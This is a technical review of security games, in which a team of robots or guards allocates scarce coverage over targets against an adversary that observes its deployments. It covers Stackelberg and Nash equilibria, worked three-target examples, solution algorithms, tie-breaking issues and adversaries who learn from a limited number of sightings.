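# Resource allocation by autonomous teams against an adversary that observes their deployments

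## The allocation problem and what the adversary can see

Resource allocation against an observing adversary is a problem in game theory and in the control of robot teams. A team must protect or hold several places with fewer agents than places, and an opponent watches where the agents go before deciding where to strike. The agents might be drones securing a region against intruders, one of the opening examples in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022). Human organisations face the same problem. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) mention coast guards positioning vessels against traffickers, grid operators holding reserves against disruption, and wildlife agencies sending rangers after poachers who adapt.

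When a team faces an opponent, the right place for an agent depends on where the opponent will strike, which in turn depends on where the opponent expects to find agents. Without an opponent, the team could send its agents where the value is greatest. Much of the theory grew out of work on guarding airports, ports and flights. *Game Theory for Security*, by An and Tambe, points out that security forces there never have enough officers to cover everything all the time, and that people are bad at making unpredictable schedules.

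### Targets, deployments and policies

Researchers call the basic model a security game. A target is a location with a value that the team wants to protect or hold. A deployment is one placement of the team's resources (in most of this report, its agents) over the targets. A policy is the rule the team uses to choose each deployment, usually a probability distribution. For example, the team might cover one pair of targets on half the days and another pair on the other half. Game theorists call a deployment a pure strategy and a policy a mixed strategy. The adversary, also called the "attacker" or "intruder" in many papers, watches the team and then acts.

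The coverage probability of a target is the chance that it is protected under the policy. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the deployments that cover the target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three targets. One deployment covers the first and second targets, another covers the second and third, and the team picks each deployment with probability 0.5. The coverage probabilities of the three targets are then 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

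Each target also carries four payoffs: what each side gets if the adversary strikes the target while it is covered, and what each side gets if it is uncovered. Cover always helps the team and hurts the adversary. If the adversary strikes target $i$, which has coverage probability $c_i$, the team's expected payoff is

$$c_i U^{\text{covered}}_i + (1 - c_i)\, U^{\text{uncovered}}_i .$$

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the other side does. In a Nash equilibrium, both sides play best responses, so neither gains by changing its strategy alone. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy first and the other responds after learning it. If the adversary breaks ties in the team's favour, the best policy for the team to commit to is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

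A game is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other's loss, and general-sum when the two can differ. A defender who mistakes a general-sum game for a zero-sum one can lose much more. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which one guard protects two targets. The targets are equally important to the defender, but the attacker gains 3 from the first and 1 from the second. A defender who knows the attacker's gains guards the first target three quarters of the time and loses a quarter of a unit on average. If the defender wrongly assumes the game is zero-sum, it splits the guard's time evenly and loses half a unit on average.

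Researchers disagree about whether real security problems are zero-sum games. Korzhyk and colleagues write that the games in deployed applications are not zero-sum, and they cite work on how an attacker may care about a target's propaganda value, or the cost of mounting the attack, when the defender does not. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) calls the zero-sum assumption mild in practice and names two scheduling systems that use it, one for coast guard patrols and one for ticket inspections. The two papers mostly discuss different systems, so both descriptions may be accurate. But a system's use of zero-sum payoffs does not show that its adversaries actually have those payoffs.

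### Three targets and two agents

For example, a team of two agents might defend three targets, worth 6, 3 and 2, against a zero-sum adversary. Each agent can fully protect one target. The team loses a target's value if the adversary attacks it when it is uncovered, and loses nothing if the attacked target is covered.

If the team permanently stations its agents on the targets worth 6 and 3, an adversary that knows this strikes the remaining target and the team loses 2. This is the smallest loss that a fixed deployment can guarantee against such an adversary, because the team would lose 3 by leaving the target worth 3 unguarded and 6 by leaving the target worth 6 unguarded.

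Now suppose one agent stays on the target worth 6 while the other tosses a fair coin each day to choose between the targets worth 3 and 2. The coverage probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. An adversary that knows about the coin, but not how it landed today, can expect to gain nothing from the first target, 1.5 from the second and 1 from the third. It does best to strike the second, so the team loses 1.5 on average. This is a smaller loss than under the best fixed deployment, although a different mix would reduce it further.

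### Knowing the policy and seeing today's deployment

Suppose instead that the adversary can see where the second agent is standing today. It strikes whichever target is empty, taking 3 on half the days and 2 on the rest, for an average of 2.5. The team would lose only 2 if the agent never moved. Compared with never moving, the coin toss reduces the team's loss by half a unit if the adversary knows only the odds, but increases it by half a unit if the adversary sees the result. A claim that randomness helps is therefore incomplete without a statement of what the adversary can see.

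The standard assumption in security games, as Gan and colleagues state it, is that the attacker learns the defender's randomised policy through surveillance but cannot observe the deployment drawn from it on the day. An, Kempe and colleagues illustrate this in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* with checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport. Attackers might drive around the entrances for 20 days, noting which ones have checkpoints, and strike a week later after finalising their plans. By then the placements they saw are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. This assumes that an attack takes too much preparation for anyone to see today's placement and strike at once. An and colleagues base the assumption on real cases and the advice of security experts, which support it reasonably well for people with elaborate plans and few resources, but much less well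 for a set of fast vehicles that can change course within seconds.

In most security games, "Stackelberg" implies only that the attacker knows the defender's policy. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026), which studies where to place intrusion detectors in a computer network, uses the word for the case in which the attacker learns the exact placement. The usage differs because the paper restricts the defender to fixed choices, on the ground that organisations find randomized responses difficult to carry out. When the policy contains no randomness, an attacker who knows the policy also knows the placement.

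### Five levels of sight

The literature covers adversaries with quite different powers of observation, and most of them fall under one of five descriptions.

1. The adversary knows the policy, and so every coverage probability, but not today's deployment.
2. The adversary has seen some past deployments and estimates the policy from them.
3. The adversary sees part of today's deployment, such as whether one particular target has a guard, before it acts.
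4. The adversary sees all of the team's positions today and acts after seeing them.
5. The adversary sees the team's movements but does not know their purpose, such as which target the team really cares about or where it means to finish.

These do not form a neat scale from least to most harmful to the team. An adversary with a handful of past sightings has a rough estimate of the policy. One that sees every current position may still fail if its attack takes time, because the defender may arrive before it finishes. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) points this out in models of patrols. Current positions do help such an attacker predict the defender's next moves, and *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) adds this advantage to the usual model.

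A team can hide its purpose even when all its movements are visible. Chen and colleagues assume that the adversary knows a short list of final allocations the team might be aiming for and must infer the true one from the team's movements. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), a defender knows which asset is real and spreads visible resources over real and decoy assets to mislead the attacker. Each resource sent to a decoy leaves one fewer for the real asset.

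Some adversaries see nothing useful. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) gives the examples of plainclothes police, whose allocation an attacker cannot observe, and malware, which typically does not study a system's past behaviour. Against such adversaries, a deployment designed for the best-informed adversary can lose more than a fixed one. In the example with three targets, an adversary that picks a target at random does the least damage against the fixed deployment on 6 and 3. It finds the empty target one time in three, for an average loss of two thirds, compared with five sixths under the coin toss.

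Agmon, Sadov and colleagues, in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, found a larger version of the same effect for robots patrolling a perimeter. In one case, neighbouring robots are 12 segments apart and an intruder needs 11 time steps to get through. Robots that never turn round always catch an intruder at 11 of the segments but always miss one at the remaining segment. If the robots turn back at random, with the probability that best protects the weakest segment, the chance of detection there rises from zero to about 0.43, but the average over all segments falls from about 0.92 to 0.58. Whether turning at random is better depends on whether the intruder knows which segment is weak.

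### What a team adds to a single guard

In the basic model, a second agent on a covered target adds nothing. If both agents in the example go to the target worth 6, the adversary takes 3, which is more than it could take from the best fixed deployment.

To avoid overlap, agents must either plan together or see what the others are doing. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, consider agents that each choose their own location, valuing it by how much their presence adds to the total value covered. They report earlier results showing that any Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total when every agent can observe the others' choices, but that the guarantee drops to $1/n$ for $n$ agents when each can observe only itself. In that case each agent acts as if it were alone, so they can all choose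 the same attractive location. Two such agents in the example would both pick the target worth 6. Terrain, weather or deliberate jamming can cut off communication and leave agents in this position. The guarantees measure value covered when no attacker chooses where to strike, so they do not directly estimate losses to an adversary.

Agents that have to travel cannot correct a bad placement at once. In *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation* (Guan, Shishika and colleagues, 2023), each side's robots can move at most one link along a map per turn, and the attacker moves after seeing the defender's new positions. A location falls when the attacker outnumbers the defender there. In one example, the defender has two robots at each of three locations, and the attacker has only two in total. The defender shifts to three, two and one. The attacker sees this, moves both its robots to the location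 with one defender, and wins. If the defender had kept two robots at each location, the attacker could not have outnumbered it anywhere.

Seeing one position can also reveal others. Xu and colleagues describe four targets and two guards, with coverage probabilities of 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 and payoffs such that the defender breaks even on average wherever the attacker strikes. The defender can produce these probabilities by guarding the first two targets together two thirds of the time and the last two together otherwise. An attacker who can check only the first target then knows the whole deployment, and the defender's average result falls from 0 to −4/3. With a more varied mix of pairs that has the same coverage probabilities, it falls only to −8/9. So when part of a deployment is visible, judging a policy requires knowing which positions tend to occur together as well as how often each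 target is covered.

### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including adversaries nobody has met, but its conclusion may not hold outside them. Blum and colleagues prove that, in zero-sum games, a defender who plans for a perfectly informed attacker loses little if the attacker has seen only a reasonable number of deployments. They also give a general-sum example where this fails. Simulation is useful for maps and teams too complicated to solve by hand, but a simulated adversary does only what its programmer thought of. Experiments with physical robots, such as those Guan and colleagues ran on a test platform at Georgia Tech, also check whether real machines can execute the plan.

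Experiments with people test the assumptions about the adversary. When Agmon and colleagues gave their 68 players no information about the patrol, the players favoured some entry points over others, whereas the theory had assumed they would choose evenly. The predictable patrol still worked best against them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the 320 participants tended to guess that a team was heading for nearby goals. Biases like these are hard to derive from first principles. It is less clear how far they apply to an experienced adversary with something to lose.

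Field evidence is the most direct but the hardest to obtain. An and Tambe describe comparisons between computed and human-made coast guard schedules, assessments by mock attackers, and a test of randomized ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro that measures recovered revenue. Inspectors can count fare evasion because it happens every day, but attacks on ports and airports are so rare that a year without one is only weak evidence that a schedule works.

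## Theory of random allocation when the adversary knows the policy

An adversary that has watched a team long enough may know its policy exactly and still not know where the agents will be today. The team must therefore choose its probabilities assuming that the adversary will strike wherever they favor it most. Most of the mathematics of security games deals with this case, and researchers still apply it to new problems. In *The Price of Covertness*, Hu, Jin and Yang (2026) study a vehicle that tries to cross moving water undetected while a defender divides a sensing budget among several sites. The defender commits to a probability distribution over ways of dividing the budget, then privately draws one of them. The vehicle knows the distribution but not the draw. In this model, concentrating sensors makes the vehicle at least as detectable on average as spreading them out, so it is optimal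 for the defender to put the whole budget at one randomly chosen site.

### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

Let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ be the coverage probabilities of $n$ targets. Write $U_d(c,i)$ for the team's expected payoff when the adversary strikes target $i$, and $U_a(c,i)$ for the adversary's, which has the same form but uses the adversary's own payoffs. The targets that give the adversary its highest expected payoff make up the attack set:

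$$\Gamma(c) = \{\, i : U_a(c,i) \ge U_a(c,j) \text{ for every target } j \,\}.$$

An adversary that best-responds always strikes somewhere in this set. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the team therefore solves

$$\max_{c \in P}\; \max_{i \in \Gamma(c)} U_d(c,i),$$

where $P$ contains every set of coverage probabilities that the team's possible deployments can produce. The inner maximum expresses the assumption that the adversary breaks ties in the team's favour.

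To solve this problem the team must know the adversary's payoffs, but the adversary needs to know only the policy. In a Nash equilibrium the adversary does not see the policy and has to work it out from the team's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the assumption that it can do so much harder to justify in practice, and suggest this may be why the deployed security systems use the Stackelberg model.

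### The best policy for the three targets

In the example with targets worth 6, 3 and 2, a strike on a target worth $v_i$ costs the team $v_i(1-c_i)$ on average. The adversary picks the target where this number is largest, so the team wants to make the largest of the three as small as possible. If one target had a higher expected loss than the other two, the team could shift a little coverage to it from them and bring the maximum down. At the optimum, then, all three losses equal some common value $L$:

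$$6(1-c_1) = 3(1-c_2) = 2(1-c_3) = L .$$

This gives $c_i = 1 - L/v_i$ for each target. Two agents supply two units of coverage in total, so

$$\left(1-\tfrac{L}{6}\right)+\left(1-\tfrac{L}{3}\right)+\left(1-\tfrac{L}{2}\right) = 3 - L = 2 ,$$

and $L = 1$. The coverage probabilities are 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2. No policy can do better, because holding the loss below 1 at every target would take more coverage at every target, and the two agents have none to spare.

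| Policy | Coverage of 6, 3 and 2 | Adversary's best target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fixed on 6 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal coverage | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 6 | 2 |
| One agent fixed on 6, fair coin for the other | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| One agent fixed on 6, best odds for the other | 1, 3/5, 2/5 | 3 or 2 | 1.2 |
| Optimal policy | 5/6, 2/3, 1/2 | any | 1 |

Covering every target equally often is the least predictable policy, but it loses as much as never moving, because it leaves the target worth 6 empty a third of the time and the adversary can always attack there. The optimal policy also leaves that target empty, but only one day in six. Keeping an agent there every day would make the target worth nothing to the adversary, but some of that protection would prevent more loss at other targets.

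In this example, randomizing one agent's position reduces the expected loss as much as adding a second fixed agent. A single agent that guards the target worth 6 two thirds of the time and the target worth 3 the rest of the time limits the expected loss to 2 at every target, which is the best that two fixed agents can do.

The team still has to turn its three probabilities into deployments. Each deployment leaves exactly one target unguarded, so its probability is the chance that this target goes unguarded. The team covers the targets worth 6 and 3 with probability 1/2, those worth 6 and 2 with probability 1/3, and those worth 3 and 2 with probability 1/6. It can choose each day's deployment by rolling a die, with 1, 2 or 3 selecting the first pair, 4 or 5 the second, and 6 the third. Both agents must follow the same roll, since agents that draw separately can end up on the same target.

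### Computing a policy for many targets

With three targets there are only three sensible deployments, but the number grows quickly as targets and resources are added. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) puts the number of ways to assign dog teams to terminals at Los Angeles International Airport at roughly 800, few enough for a computer to list. With 100 targets and 10 resources there are $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ assignments. The fastest earlier method for general Stackelberg games, which worked from a list of every assignment, already took nearly five minutes on average with 20 targets and 5 resources.

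They solve this by working directly with the coverage probabilities, which reduces the policy to 100 numbers. This discards nothing that affects the payoffs, which depend only on which target the adversary strikes and whether it is covered. They also prove that if any agent can cover any target, every set of coverage probabilities that adds up to the number of agents corresponds to some mix of deployments. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games*, an optimal policy for $n$ targets never needs more than $n+1$ different deployments.

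One of their algorithms, called ORIGAMI, is simple enough to follow by hand. It starts with the target that the adversary would most like to find empty and covers it until the next target is equally attractive. It then covers both until a third becomes equally attractive, and so on. In the three-target example:

1. Half a unit of coverage on the target worth 6 brings its expected loss down to 3, level with the second target.
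2. Raising the coverage to 2/3 on the first target and 1/3 on the second brings both losses down to 2, level with the third. The team has now used one unit, the equivalent of one agent.
3. The second unit goes to all three targets in the proportions 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which keep the losses equal as they fall. The result is 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2.

The procedure stops early if some target reaches full coverage, because the team then cannot make that target any less attractive. It also works in general-sum security games, provided that any agent can be sent to any target.

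Conitzer and Sandholm gave a more general method in 2006. For each target $i$ in turn, the team asks which policy would serve it best among all those that make the adversary willing to strike $i$:

$$\max_{c \in P}\; U_d(c,i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_a(c,i) \ge U_a(c,j) \text{ for every } j .$$

Each of these questions is a linear program, which fast general methods can solve. The team solves one for every target and adopts the policy with the highest answer. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, later merged these programs into one. However, larger programs take longer to solve, and a program that lists every possible deployment may be enormous.

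### Why routes and schedules make the problem hard

Agents are often limited in where they can go. An air marshal's next flight must leave from where the last one landed. A patrol boat can reach only nearby positions in the next ten minutes. Such restrictions shrink the set $P$ and can rule out coverage that the number of agents would otherwise allow. Kiekintveld and colleagues describe one agent with two possible schedules, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other covering targets 2 and 3. The agent cannot cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each while leaving target 2 uncovered, because both schedules include target 2.

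*The Mysteries of Security Games* shows that the difficulty of solving these games depends on how the agents can move, which determines the set of possible deployments. For any given set, there is a fast method for solving the game if and only if there is a fast method for finding the single deployment that collects the most weight when each target is assigned a weight. This equivalence holds for zero-sum games, strong Stackelberg equilibria, and the best or worst Nash equilibria, so neither general-sum payoffs nor the choice of equilibrium makes these games fundamentally harder.

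A technique called column generation lets a computer build a policy from this one question, as the three-target example shows. Suppose the team begins with only one deployment, which covers the targets worth 6 and 3.

1. The adversary strikes the target worth 2. Only that target now carries any weight, so the computer looks for a deployment that covers it and finds the pair worth 6 and 2.
2. With these two deployments available, the best mix uses the first 3/5 of the time and loses 1.2. The adversary's best reply in odds is to strike the target worth 3 with probability 2/5 and the target worth 2 with probability 3/5.
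3. Multiplying each attack probability by the value at stake gives weights of 0, 6/5 and 6/5. The heaviest deployment covers the targets worth 3 and 2, which the team had not considered.
4. With all three deployments the best mix loses 1. No further deployment collects more weight than those already in use, so the computer stops.

The weight question is easy for some kinds of movement. If any agent can cover any target, the best choice is the heaviest ones. If each agent can reach only certain targets, standard matching algorithms quickly pair agents with targets. If boats or rangers move step by step through space and time, the question becomes a standard network flow problem. It is harder when each agent covers a group of targets and the groups overlap, or when protecting one target takes several scarce tools at once, as in airport passenger screening.

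*Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) had already shown that fast algorithms exist for some kinds of schedule, but that other kinds make the problem NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, but a particular team's schedule may be much easier than the worst case. In tests by Kiekintveld and colleagues with realistic air marshal data, even simple heuristics produced joint assignments close to the optimal coverage.

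### When a simple policy is nearly as good

A team that cannot compute the best policy may lose little by using a rough one. In the three-target example, a simple rule is to share coverage in proportion to value. This gives the target worth 6 more than full coverage, so the team caps its coverage at 1 and splits the other agent's time three to two between the remaining targets. The loss is 1.2, compared with 1 under the best policy. Equal coverage is just as simple but loses 2, because it ignores what the targets are worth.

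*When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) studies a related problem, in which an administrator spreads inspectors over several locations and fines anyone caught cheating. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard, but the paper proves that a greedy method, which repeatedly sends the next bit of inspection to wherever it achieves the most, obtains at least half the best possible payoff. With one additional inspector, the greedy method does at least as well as the best allocation without that inspector. Hiring one more inspector might therefore help more than buying better allocation software.

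In a case study of parking enforcement at Stanford University, Jalota and colleagues calculated that their algorithms would raise permit earnings by more than $300,000 a year, or about 2%, over existing practice. Each user in their model decides only whether to cheat at their own location, so covering one location badly leads to losses only there. In a security game, the attacker can look for the weakest target, and one badly covered target can determine the entire loss, so the proofs do not carry over. Even within their own model, Jalota and colleagues find that a greedy method can do arbitrarily badly once general constraints limit where inspectors can go.

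### When it helps to be seen

In a zero-sum game, an adversary gains nothing from knowing the team's policy if that policy is optimal. For example, suppose three targets are worth 6, 3 and 2. An adversary that knows nothing about the team's habits can strike them with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, respectively. Its expected gain is then 1 whichever target the team leaves empty, the same as for an adversary that knows every coverage probability.

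In general-sum games the team may gain from being observed. Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

| | Column c | Column d |
|---|---|---|
| Row a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader should play row a, which gives it a higher payoff than row b in either column. The follower can work this out and chooses column c, so the leader gets 1. The leader would do better if the follower chose column d, and it can make that choice worthwhile for the follower by publicly committing to play row b often enough. If the leader commits to playing each row half the time, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. The leader then averages 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour by choosing column d.

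Both the commitment and the randomness raise the leader's payoff. A leader that publicly commits to always playing row b gets 2, and mixing in row a adds the remaining half point. The leader would gain nothing from a promise that the follower could not see or did not believe, because the leader would always be tempted to go back to row a.

A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, as long as the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader could always commit to its own equilibrium strategy, and the follower's response would be at least as good for the leader as in the equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir show that committing is also at least as good for the leader as any correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted third party privately recommends an action to each player. Conitzer and Korzhyk give a short proof of this stronger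 result.

### Whether the team needs to know if it is being watched

A team often cannot tell whether the adversary has studied its policy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games the team can use the same policy either way. Their condition is that any subset of a schedule is also a schedule, meaning that an agent that can cover a group of targets on one trip can also cover any part of that group and skip the rest. Under this condition, every policy that is optimal against an adversary that knows it is also a Nash equilibrium policy. The airport checkpoint problem satisfies the condition because each checkpoint covers one place, and the three-target example satisfies it too.

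The proof starts from the fact that, even when the payoffs in a security game are general-sum, the team's Nash equilibrium policies are exactly those that minimize the adversary's best expected payoff. Suppose a team committed to a policy that left the adversary with more than this minimum. It could switch to one that achieves the minimum, then remove a little cover from the targets in the original attack set so that they remain the most attractive. Those targets would still have more cover than under the original policy. The adversary would strike the same targets and the team would do better, so the original policy could not have been optimal. The argument only works if agents can remove cover from some targets without changing the cover on the others.

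The same paper gives an example of what can go wrong when they cannot. One guard chooses between two circuits. The first covers targets 1 and 2, and the second covers targets 3 and 4, which are of little interest to the adversary.

| | Team: covered, uncovered | Adversary: covered, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| Target 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |
| Targets 3 and 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

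The team much prefers a strike on target 1. If the adversary is watching, the guard should spend half its time on each circuit. The adversary then expects 3.5 from either target and strikes target 1, and the team averages 9.5. Any more time on the first circuit would make target 2 the better choice for the adversary, so the guard spends half its time at places nobody wants to attack, only to keep target 1 attractive.

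If the adversary is not watching, the guard cannot influence it this way and has no reason to visit targets 3 and 4. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard stays on the first circuit, the adversary strikes target 2, and the team gets −2. So knowing whether the adversary is watching matters a great deal to this team.

Air marshals face a similar restriction because they must fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the marshal would have to promise not to intervene in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe the promise.

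The equivalence can also fail when the adversary strikes several targets at once, even if every agent can go anywhere. In another of the paper's examples, one guard defends three targets against two simultaneous strikes. A strike on the first target loses the team 11 if the target is uncovered and 10 if it is covered. A strike on either of the others loses it 3 if the target is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. Covering the first target barely reduces the damage there, but it can deter a watching adversary from striking it. The team's best commitment is to guard the first target two thirds of the time. The adversary then strikes the other two, and the team loses 5 on average. An adversary that is not watching cannot be deterred this way, so in the only Nash equilibrium the guard never covers the first target, the adversary always strikes it, and the team loses 12.5.

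To find out how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many combinations of schedules and resources. With a single strike, the best policy to commit to failed to be a Nash policy in fewer than 6% of games, even when agents could not skip targets, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three strikes, failures were common across a wide range of settings. An airport facing one attacker can therefore be much more confident that the best policy to commit to is also a Nash policy than a team of drones facing several intruders can.

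For the remaining cases, Korzhyk and colleagues propose a game in which the adversary sees the policy with some probability. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr study this model in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*. The team can use it to calculate a compromise, but still has to estimate the probability that the adversary is watching.

The equivalence theorem also assumes that an adversary that is not watching plays an equilibrium strategy. An adversary that strikes at random violates this assumption. Against such an adversary, the optimal policy for the three targets still loses 1, while the fixed deployment loses two thirds.

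### What happens when the adversary is indifferent

Strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an adversary with several equally good targets will choose the one that is best for the team. There is little reason to expect this of an enemy. Optimal policies also tend to create such ties, because a team that gives no target more cover than it needs will often leave the adversary indifferent between targets.

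The adversary's indifference between targets does no harm in a zero-sum game, because targets that are equally good for the adversary are equally bad for the team. It can matter a lot in a general-sum game. Korzhyk and colleagues describe three targets that are equally attractive to the adversary and one guard who earns 1, 2 or 3 for catching the adversary at the first, second or third. If the guard divides its time equally, the adversary is indifferent, but the guard averages 1 if the adversary chooses the third target and only 1/3 if it chooses the first.

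The standard reply is that the guard can break the tie by spending slightly less time at the third target and slightly more at the other two. The adversary then strictly prefers the third, and the team averages just under 1. Kiekintveld and colleagues gave this reason for adopting the strong form of the equilibrium, though they claimed only that such an adjustment is often possible. They also adopted it because an optimal policy may not exist if the adversary is instead assumed to break ties against the team.

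Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that the adjustment can be impossible when agents have fixed schedules. In one of their examples, a single guard can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4.

| | Team: covered, uncovered | Adversary: covered, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Target 2 | 100, 0 | −2, 2 |
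| Target 3 | 2, −2 | −3, 3 |
| Target 4 | 30, −3 | −8, 4 |

The strong Stackelberg policy divides the guard's time equally. The adversary then expects 0 from each of the first three targets and −2 from the fourth. If it breaks the tie in the team's favour by striking target 2, the team averages 50. But no small adjustment to the policy makes the adversary strictly prefer target 2. It prefers target 3, where it has the most to gain, if the first three targets get slightly less cover, and target 1, where it has the least to lose, if they get slightly more. In both cases the team gets about 0.

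The team does better if the guard spends just over 9/14 of its time on the first three targets. The adversary then strictly prefers target 4, and the team averages about 8.8. Guo and colleagues call the policy that guarantees the highest payoff in this way an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. To find it, the team discards every target that it could never make the adversary strictly prefer, then solves the remaining game as usual. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this took about as long as computing the ordinary equilibrium.

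They also prove that the standard reply does hold when agents can skip targets, provided the target already has some cover, because the team can then lower the cover on that target without changing the cover on any other. The same freedom to skip targets, such as stops on a route, also makes watched and unwatched teams use the same policy.

In ten sets of random games with several resources and fixed schedules, the payoff predicted by the strong Stackelberg equilibrium was higher than any small adjustment to the policy could guarantee in 18% to 38% of games. In 4% to 14% of games, a different policy would have guaranteed a higher payoff. Much of the time, the team would therefore have chosen the right policy but overestimated its payoff. This can still be costly if the team uses that estimate to decide how many agents to buy.

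These percentages probably overstate how often exact failures would occur with real payoffs. Guo and colleagues drew payoffs from whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes exact coincidences common, and their example of targets 1 to 4 relies on one. If target 2 were worth 0.01 more to the adversary, covered or not, the team could make it the strict favourite. But this would offer little protection in practice, because the guard would have to divide its time equally to within half a percentage point, and the adversary would have to notice and care about a difference of at most 0.01.

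Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, find a similar weakness in Stackelberg games generally. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another response that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal commitment is either deterministic or unstable.

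As long as the follower's best response stays the same, the leader's payoff changes linearly as the leader changes its odds. The leader therefore does best at either a pure strategy or a point where the follower is indifferent between two responses. Those two responses would give the leader the same payoff only by coincidence. In the game with rows a and b, the leader does best at even odds, where column d gives it 2.5 and column c gives it 0.5.

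This is consistent with the standard reply. Bulinski and colleagues restate von Stengel and Zamir's result that, in almost all games, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimal payoff even if the follower breaks ties against it. A leader that plays row a 49% of the time makes column d strictly better for the follower and averages 2.49. But the follower then gains only 0.02 by choosing correctly, and if it makes a small mistake or slightly misjudges the odds, the leader's payoff drops to 0.49. Playing row a 40% of the time lowers the leader's payoff to 2.4, but the follower then loses ten times as much by choosing wrongly. Bulinski and colleagues therefore recommend policies that allow for a follower whose choice is only nearly optimal.

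Their theorem does not strictly cover security games. It assumes that the leader's payoff can differ freely for every combination of actions, but in a security game the payoff depends only on which target is struck and whether that target is covered. Payoffs drawn at random would almost never fit this pattern. The example of the guard who earns 1, 2 or 3 shows that the same instability can still occur. Zero-sum games are always stable, as Bulinski and colleagues note, so the optimal policy for the targets worth 6, 3 and 2 needs no adjustment.

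The standard reply therefore works for a team whose agents can skip targets and whose adversary knows the allocation probabilities exactly and never errs. A team with fixed routes should check what payoff its policy guarantees before relying on the equilibrium payoff. Any team in a general-sum game has reason to give up a little expected payoff so that the adversary clearly prefers the target the team wants it to choose.

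## Theory of adversaries who learn from a limited number of sightings

Real adversaries have to estimate a team's policy from the deployments they see, and researchers disagree about how the team should respond. An and colleagues design policies against an adversary with a limited number of sightings and report large gains over the usual policy, which assumes the adversary has full knowledge of the team's policy. Blum and colleagues argue that in zero-sum games the usual policy may be good enough.

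Both groups assume the same kind of surveillance. The team chooses a fixed policy and draws each day's deployment from it, independently of earlier days. The adversary sees $k$ whole deployments before it strikes.

### From sightings to an estimate

The adversary in Blum and colleagues' model assumes that the team uses each deployment in proportion to how often the adversary has seen it. If it has seen one deployment once and another twice, it believes that the team uses the first one third of the time and the second two thirds of the time.

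An and colleagues use Bayesian updating, in which the adversary starts with a belief about the policy, called a prior, and revises it after each sighting. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a stock of imaginary sightings. If the adversary starts with $w_A$ imaginary sightings of deployment $A$ and then really sees it $o_A$ times in $k$ days, it estimates the probability of $A$ as

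$$\frac{w_A + o_A}{W + k},$$

where $W$ is the total number of imaginary sightings. If $W$ is zero, this is just the observed frequency. The larger $W$ is, the more slowly the adversary learns.

The two methods can lead to different strikes. In the example with targets worth 6, 3 and 2, suppose the adversary has seen one deployment, with the agents on 6 and 3. If it goes by frequencies, it concludes that the target worth 2 is always empty and strikes there. If it is Bayesian and starts with one imaginary sighting of each deployment, it estimates that the three targets are empty with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Its expected gains are then 1.5, 0.75 and 1, so it strikes the target worth 6.

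A team that knew it faced this Bayesian adversary could leave its agents on the targets worth 6 and 3 every day and lose nothing. But if the adversary saw that deployment three times instead of once, it would strike the target worth 2, and the team would lose 2.

More sightings do not always help the adversary. An and colleagues give an example with one guard, two targets worth 1 and 0.99, and a Bayesian adversary. After one sighting, the adversary strikes whichever target it saw empty, and the team can limit its average loss to 0.497. After two sightings, the adversary may have seen each target guarded once, and it then strikes the more valuable one. A team that anticipates this guards the more valuable target about 61% of the time and reduces its average loss to 0.469. However, an adversary that knew the 61% would strike the other target and raise the average loss to about 0.60.

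### Experiments with tailored policies

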